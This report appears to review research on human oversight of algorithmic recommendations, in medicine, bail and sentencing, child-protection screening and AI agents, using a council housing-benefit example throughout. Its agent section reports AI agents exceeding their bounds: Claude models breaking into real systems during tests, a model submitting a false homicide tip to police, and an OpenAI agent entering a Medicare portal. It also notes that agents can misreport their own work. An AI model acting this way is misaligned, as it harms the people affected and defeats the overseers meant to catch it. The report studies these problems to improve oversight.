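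In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had access to it.

Expecting staff and the system together to outperform either one alone is a demanding standard, though. An organisation can't always know in advance which of the two will perform better, and the law may not let it use the system alone. A combination that outperforms its existing staff may still be worth having.

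### Discriminatory advice

A reviewer may also have to notice that a system treats a group unfairly, which is seldom visible in a single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this problem in an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that involved repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

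Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. People's stated preferences, such as for applicants from their own country, influenced their choices about as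 much with either AI as without one.

Reviewers can ignore a lot of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. If a system recommends the man in each of 100 pairs, where the man and woman are equally good, reviewers who follow it 55 per cent of the time will choose 55 men and 45 women. Their 45 overrides would look like vigorous oversight in a log.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports the Joint Research Centre's conclusion that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for people with incentives like those of its participants. But nobody paid the professionals to be fair, and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one on the researchers' measure. In interviews, some participants said they would put their company's interests before their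 own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Overseers might do better if their job was to prevent discrimination and they could see the totals for men and women.

### Too much trust and too little

The radiologists who accepted wrong categories showed automation bias, a term that also covers missing what a system does not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. This matters to the council because its software flags only refusals, and an officer who did look at a payment would see it already marked "pay".

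The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's output when they have good reason to accept it. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results this way, because most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence. If both are based on the same faint shadow on a scan, their agreement should count for less than two separate signs of disease.

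Inexperience seems to make automation bias more likely, at least when the reader can't easily check the advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bad advice from people may be just as harmful. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

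Aversion to AI may stem more from overconfidence than from distrust of machines. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI looked confident. They could therefore dismiss its predictions too readily on some claims and be too passive on others, so a campaign to raise or lower trust in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

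Trust also changes with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that hospital radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the system's second year of use. They may have learned that the system was good or begun checking less carefully.

### Explanations

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested several remedies, including teaching users how a system reasons. A reviewer who can see the reasoning might then spot where it goes wrong.

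Explanations often make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at telling whether it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations are still useful if most of the advice is right, because people override less of the correct advice, but they don't help a tenant who is wrongly refused with a convincing explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who assessed factual claims found explanations helpful but relied on wrong advice just as much.

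The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

Explanations seem to work better when they make checking quicker. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for court cases that a creditor can win because the other side never responded. The reviewer must confirm that the paperwork meets each legal requirement, and the tool cites the relevant passages. Reviewers with the tool were 6.0 per cent more accurate and over 25 per cent faster. The council's software could likewise show the line of a bank statement that puts a tenant over the savings limit, but it has nothing comparable to show for a score of 72.

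Another approach, evaluative AI, sets out evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the person to weigh them, instead of recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to pick the legal provision that a piece of online content broke. When the AI's answer was wrong but close, people with evaluative support chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than those with a conventional explanation. The advantage was smaller when the AI's answer was further from the correct one.

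Listing alternatives may not be enough to help people catch an AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped when its first choice was right, but made no meaningful difference when its first choice was wrong.

### Confidence, training and judging first

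Dratsch also suggested showing the probability of each output so that reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful ones. But in the fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI's output appeared confident, so errors presented with high confidence would get the least scrutiny. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying confidence.

A designer can go further and hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomised 259 clinicians either to see inaccurate predictions or to have the system withhold them. Withholding the predictions reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more ill patients. The increase in missed patients occurred only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. Perhaps these clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient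 was well.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose dividing the work by the AI's confidence instead. In their experiment, the best policy was to automate the claims the AI was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Helping people with the confident cases as well added almost nothing. This fits the break-even calculation, because reviewers have more to gain where errors are common. The policy works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

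Training reviewers has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In a trial Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions from a language model made 44 doctors' reasoning less accurate, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training in how AI works. The trial had no untrained group, so it is possible they would have done even worse without the course.

If the council hid the score until the officer had read the file, it would be using the safeguard that failed in the heart-sound experiment, where participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's. Once the system had started to fail, participants' first answers were better than their revised ones, so the officer's first view may still be useful. The council could therefore keep the officer's first decision on record and, when it disagreed with the score, send the case to a second officer, who would see the file but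 not know which answer came from the software. No experiment described here tested that arrangement.

### Planted errors

Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only one image in ten showed such a cell, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells on average. Adding more reviewers didn't help at that point, because when most reviewers miss a cell, a majority vote misses it too.

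One remedy is to mix in cases with known answers. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they were right. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. Among the known images, the share was a fifth for some participants and half for others. People who saw more cancerous cells among the known images missed fewer among the unlabelled ones but also raised more false alarms.

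No AI made suggestions in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence for planting errors in a reviewer's caseload. The false alarms would matter a great deal to the council because, with a system that is 95 per cent accurate, each percentage point that planted errors add to *f* cancels out a gain of 19 points in *d*. Among the refusals alone, it cancels out a gain of only four points.

### What a laboratory leaves out

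Most of these experiments used far more errors than a working system would make. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues eventually made all of them wrong. If people miss more when errors are rare, reviewers at work may catch a smaller share than the experiments suggest. Reviewers at work may also be tired, in a hurry or under pressure from a manager, and an experiment in a quiet room doesn't reproduce those conditions.

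Other differences could favour the reviewer at work. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did improve when they had contextual information that the AI lacked. An officer who can phone the landlord has a similar advantage, which the participants listening to heart sounds lacked. Her mistakes also affect real people, which may make her more careful. A short experiment also can't show how reviewing changes over years, as the falling rejection rate for lung clots suggests it can.

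Large trials in real clinics give a more favourable picture of humans and AI working together. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44 per cent. However, the trial compared two ways of organising screening and didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, so the good results could have come mostly from the AI's own accuracy.

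The experiments are also too short to show whether any particular person is good enough. Each participant in the heart-sound study saw only 20 correct suggestions, so one wrong override put that person's *f* at 5 per cent, more than twice the 2.1 per cent limit for a system that is 95 per cent accurate. To be reasonably sure that an officer is below that limit, the council would have to see her review about 140 correct outputs without overturning any. For the 0.4 per cent limit, it would need about 740, which would take 37 hours at three minutes each. The council would need to know the right answers to these claims, but it could spread them over a year of her ordinary work.

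## How officials and professionals use recommendations at work

Judges and social workers who use scores make decisions with real consequences, and some can find out things the score leaves out. Researchers can rarely randomize who gets a score in these jobs, so most of the studies use a cut-off, a change in the law or a software fault to estimate the software's effect.

### Sentencing in Virginia

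In the 1990s Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points-based score to identify candidates among people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the judge received a cover sheet with a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but was free to ignore the recommendation.

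*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose risk scores fell just below the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison with similar defendants just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants who received it avoided jail or prison.

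Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after 2002. Courts locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, though more of them had high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges tend to be more lenient with them because of their youth. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides are mistakes if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame. In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude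 that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions in which judges using the score also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

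The main weakness of the Virginia evidence is that judges rarely decide alone. Most convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate, so some of the departures may reflect prosecutors' decisions rather than judges'. About 30 per cent of the defendants who seemed eligible never got a score.

### Bail in Kentucky

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. In early 2011, Kentucky court staff rated each arrested person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, and could tell the judge the rating over the phone. In June, a new law added a recommendation that people with low or moderate ratings should not have to pay to get out of jail. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

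In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. High-risk cases got no recommendation, so they show what would probably have happened without one. Compared with those cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without a payment rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent. Some of the rise may have occurred because the law made judges consider ratings they had previously ignored. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

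Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If someone commits a crime after a judge releases them, the judge can say she followed the official advice. This fits the results, but Albright didn't measure judges' fear of blame. The recommendation was in a statute, so judges may instead have taken it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The data also cover less than three months before the change.

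Judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, whereas the actual increase was 4 points.

### Which judges improve on a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to find out whether judges' overrides were good decisions. The city's 62 bail judges received a report on each defendant with risk scores and a recommendation. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

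For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, Angelova and colleagues compared how many of those 80 missed court or were rearrested with how many would have done so if the city had released the 80 with the lowest scores. Because the number of releases is the same, a strict judge doesn't look skilful just because she jails more people. As in the New York bail study, cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

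The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode recommendations about equally often and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the score left out, such as signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

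These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. They also assume that judges were only trying to prevent missed court dates and rearrests, as the law required. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The judges also had little chance to learn anything for themselves, because they generally decided from the report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

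### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk reports, a worker who decides against an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

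For a time, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the software showed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores, which let them compare reports for which workers had seen similar scores, some correct and some wrong. If workers had simply followed the scores they saw, they would have investigated both kinds equally often.

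Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have picked the right ones, because more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they investigated.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the software marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and still investigated 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly put in that group.

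The workers could do this because they had information the faulty score lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that newer workers might not do as well.

The wrong scores were not randomly assigned, and most were close to the correct ones. The "correct" score is only a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it may still have been wrong about the child. Workers corrected individual cases but don't seem to have discovered the fault behind the wrong scores.

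### Racial disparities in the same county

Call workers may also have made the county's decisions less racially unequal than the score alone would have. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a high score. These are their results from corrected county data:

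| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The racial gap in the workers' decisions is much smaller than the score's, but almost the same as before the tool arrived. So the workers mostly prevented the score from widening the gap. The comparison also exaggerates their contribution somewhat, because the hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of more children of both races. A fairer test would have held the total number of investigations constant, as the bail study did with releases.

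It is unclear whether workers using the score were more accurate than the score alone. The score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that people can work well with a predictive score comes from a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years, but only for families chosen at random.

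Children in the first group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. The number of investigations didn't change, but the teams chose better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when they had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they didn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm.

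The teams did not investigate children with high scores any more often than before. The score mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score prompted the teams to discuss who had custody and what had changed at home. A family with a long history might have been visited recently, in which case another visit would add little.

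Some of the results are statistically fragile. Chance alone would produce a difference in injuries at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, though a broader measure of harm gave somewhat stronger evidence. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, but they couldn't test this directly for legal and practical reasons.

### Information, time and blame

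Reviewers seem to improve on a score when they have relevant information that it leaves out. The call workers had information from the call, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a similar result from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. But extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides, since most of the bail judges had some and used it badly.

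Reviewers also need time to find and use this information. In Colorado, almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, including those the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. This doesn't prove that longer discussions helped, because the teams spent longer on harder cases, and none of these studies randomly varied the time per case.

The US news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine care and doesn't deny anyone treatment, because the review happens after treatment. That is a fair point about treatment, but a patient may still get a bill that no doctor has properly considered. A doctor may not be needed if software is only matching a diagnosis to a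 list of approved tests, but then having a doctor sign the decision adds nothing.

Finally, people consider who will be blamed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the extra caution made little difference to missed court dates and rearrests.

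A low score can also protect a lenient judge. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, yet sentences fell on average after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer giving a short sentence to someone the score had not marked as high-risk.

Scrutiny may matter outside the courts too. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who match homeless people with services. When places opened up in a service, caseworkers directed more of their overrides towards it. The study attributes this to overrides having less of a downside and attracting less scrutiny when there are places to spare.

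### What an override rate can show

Officials in some public systems rarely override the software's recommendations. In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a rights group, reported that staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. In Spain, the Eticas Foundation found that police kept the risk level from VioGén, a system that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence, about 95 per cent of the time.

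*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is nominal. A very low rate is a good reason to investigate, especially in Poland, where heavy workloads and some managers discouraged overrides, but it isn't proof. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it in only 1 per cent of cases, which is almost the same rate as someone who accepted every recommendation without opening a file.

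A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of the judges made things worse by doing so. In Colorado, a manager who counted how often teams investigated the highest-scoring children would have concluded that the teams were ignoring the score, when it was helping them.

Decisions can also change greatly while the override rate stays nearly steady. In June 2017, the software that US immigration officers used stopped recommending release for anyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the software now made it far more often. Supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers approved. Albright cites a finding that the overall release rate fell by half.

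To learn whether its officers' overrides are any good, the council could plant files with known answers, or it could check claims that they have already decided. Suppose it divides the 1,000 claims marked "refuse" at random between two officers, so that each gets 500, about 100 of them from entitled tenants. Both officers override 100 refusals. The council then fully checks 20 of the claims that each officer overturned and 20 that she let stand:

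| | Entitled tenants among 20 overturned refusals | Entitled tenants among 20 refusals that stood |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 16 | 1 |
| Second officer | 4 | 4 |

The first officer is finding the system's mistakes, while the second is doing no better than picking claims at random. Checking 40 claims for each of the two officers, at five hours per claim, would take 400 hours. The council has to check the refusals that stood as well as the ones that were overturned, so that it can tell how many entitled tenants each officer missed.

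## Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by taking many actions, such as running code, sending messages and filling in forms, and chooses most of those actions itself. Someone who oversees an agent faces a long series of small steps, whereas an officer who reviews a score has only one output to accept or reject. Harm may come from the combined effect of these steps.

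Suppose a council has an agent handle housing-benefit claims from start to finish. A tenant's payslip is missing, so the agent emails her to ask for it, but the address in the file is out of date. After 14 days the agent records "no response" and closes the claim. An officer who saw any one of these steps would probably approve it. But the tenant loses her rent money, and because the agent closed the claim instead of refusing it, there is no refusal for an officer to review.

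### User and overseer at once

The person who uses an agent often also oversees it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the user has to get their own work done through the agent while approving its actions, checking its results and anticipating problems. These roles conflict because every careful check delays the work the user wanted to hand over.

A person overseeing an agent may also have to approve an action without seeing how it fits into the plan. A request to delete a folder can look the same whether or not the agent has already copied the contents, and if it hasn't, the deletion could be disastrous. Some agents present a plan first, which helps. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and also warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own work.

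The record of an agent's actions soon becomes too long to read. If the council's agent takes 40 actions per claim, it takes 400,000 a year. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 1,100 hours, over a fifth of the time officers would need to decide every claim themselves. An officer also couldn't discover in ten seconds that an email address was old.

AI companies have this problem on a much larger scale. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one a minute for 1,700 hours a year would need about 90 years to get through them. An earlier, smaller search, which also relied on AI agents,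 had missed a set of records containing a January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and knowing what state the plant is in, which is hard for someone who hasn't been running it.

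The operator of an automated system has to take over when something unusual happens, and so needs more skill than the average operator of a manual plant. Long before Green, Bainbridge objected to having people check a system that decides better than they do. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

She also noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, an officer who joins the council in 2030 may oversee its agent without ever having decided a claim, whereas the officers who oversee it now may have decided thousands.

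### Does overseeing agents wear away skill?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and go further. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent produces more than its overseer can check, so she starts to approve things out of habit.
2. She no longer does the work herself, so her skill at it fades.
3. With less skill, she catches fewer of the agent's mistakes.
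4. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, so careless approvals reward work that is easy to wave through.

Direct evidence for the first step comes from people who approve agents' actions and review their code. The best-known measurement of the second comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

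Critics suggested that workload could explain the drop. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, far more than in the first. The clinics also did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients. Perhaps the doctors could still find the growths but had got used to concentrating less.

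The third step is mostly an inference. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI will presumably also notice fewer of those the AI misses, but the Polish study didn't test this. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite here shows people taking shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. To establish the step, researchers would have to follow overseers of agents for a year or more, measure their skill at the underlying work, and count the errors they miss.

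Mitchell and colleagues call the fourth step a potential feedback loop. Parts of it are well supported, since people tend to prefer agreeable answers. But the loop also depends on how developers use approvals, and a developer could break it by comparing approvals with the results of careful audits.

### How often people approve without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't looking. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, about half of active command-line users had written a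 rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

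The testers weren't working on their own code, so programmers with a stake in the code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the study supported a change to its product. These objections apply less to the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, though testers who completed 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

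That is plausible for software, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. But users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. These interruptions show that users were paying attention to whether the job was going well, but they are much weaker evidence of whether users would notice a harmful action in a job that seemed to be going fine.

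*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who review agents' finished code before a project accepts it, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

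Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since there would be less to comment on. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. The rise in interruptions does suggest some adaptation, but it comes from a field where mistakes are unusually easy to test for. The council can't test a closed claim the way a programmer can run code to see whether it crashes.

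### A false tip and a health portal

An incident from 2026 shows how hard it can be to hold someone to account for what an agent did. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police about it, 81 days after the incident.

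Nobody chose the police site, because the selection was random. People at Anthropic had made the human decision earlier, when they set a model to work on real webpages and let it submit forms. They could have foreseen that some forms would reach real people, even if they couldn't have predicted this one. Afterwards, the police had the tip in their records but no obvious way to tell that an AI had written it. Anthropic could have found out much more easily, but only if someone looked through its records.

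Anthropic eventually answered for the incident by telling the police, briefing the White House on the cases that involved US government agencies, and saying it was changing the model's training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the incidents it covers had minimal real-world effects. That may well be true, but the people affected had to rely on the company to discover the incident, judge how serious it was and tell them.

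The other incident involved an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whoever gave the agent its task may not have intended it to access Medicare. The government is accountable to patients for what happens to their data, but for months it couldn't investigate or explain the intrusion because it didn't know about it. Incident-reporting laws are meant to shorten such delays, but they depend on companies noticing the incidents.

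### Approving only what can't be undone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. For example, a developer could require an agent that is able to close claims to ask before closing one.

One option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the council's agent would need approval 3,200 times a year instead of 400,000. An officer who spent three minutes on each request would need 160 hours a year.

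Requiring approval only for irreversible actions does not protect against harm that builds up through reversible ones. The agent could close the tenant's claim without asking because the council can reopen it, but she may lose her flat before anyone does. The council would do better to ask what the affected person can undo. Someone also has to sort actions into reversible and irreversible, and if software does this, the officer never sees the irreversible actions it wrongly labels reversible.

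### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the oversight before the agent starts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would gain nothing by delegating, but a periodic summary would not be detailed enough to show whether the agent was respecting her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. So she writes down rules, priorities and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

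A human assistant would pick up much of this from coworkers, or by asking why something matters. Baum and colleagues think an agent can't be relied on to learn that way, so its instructions have to state the reasons. The council might tell its agent never to close a claim until it has tried to reach the tenant by email and by post, and to send an officer any claim that involves a disabled relative.

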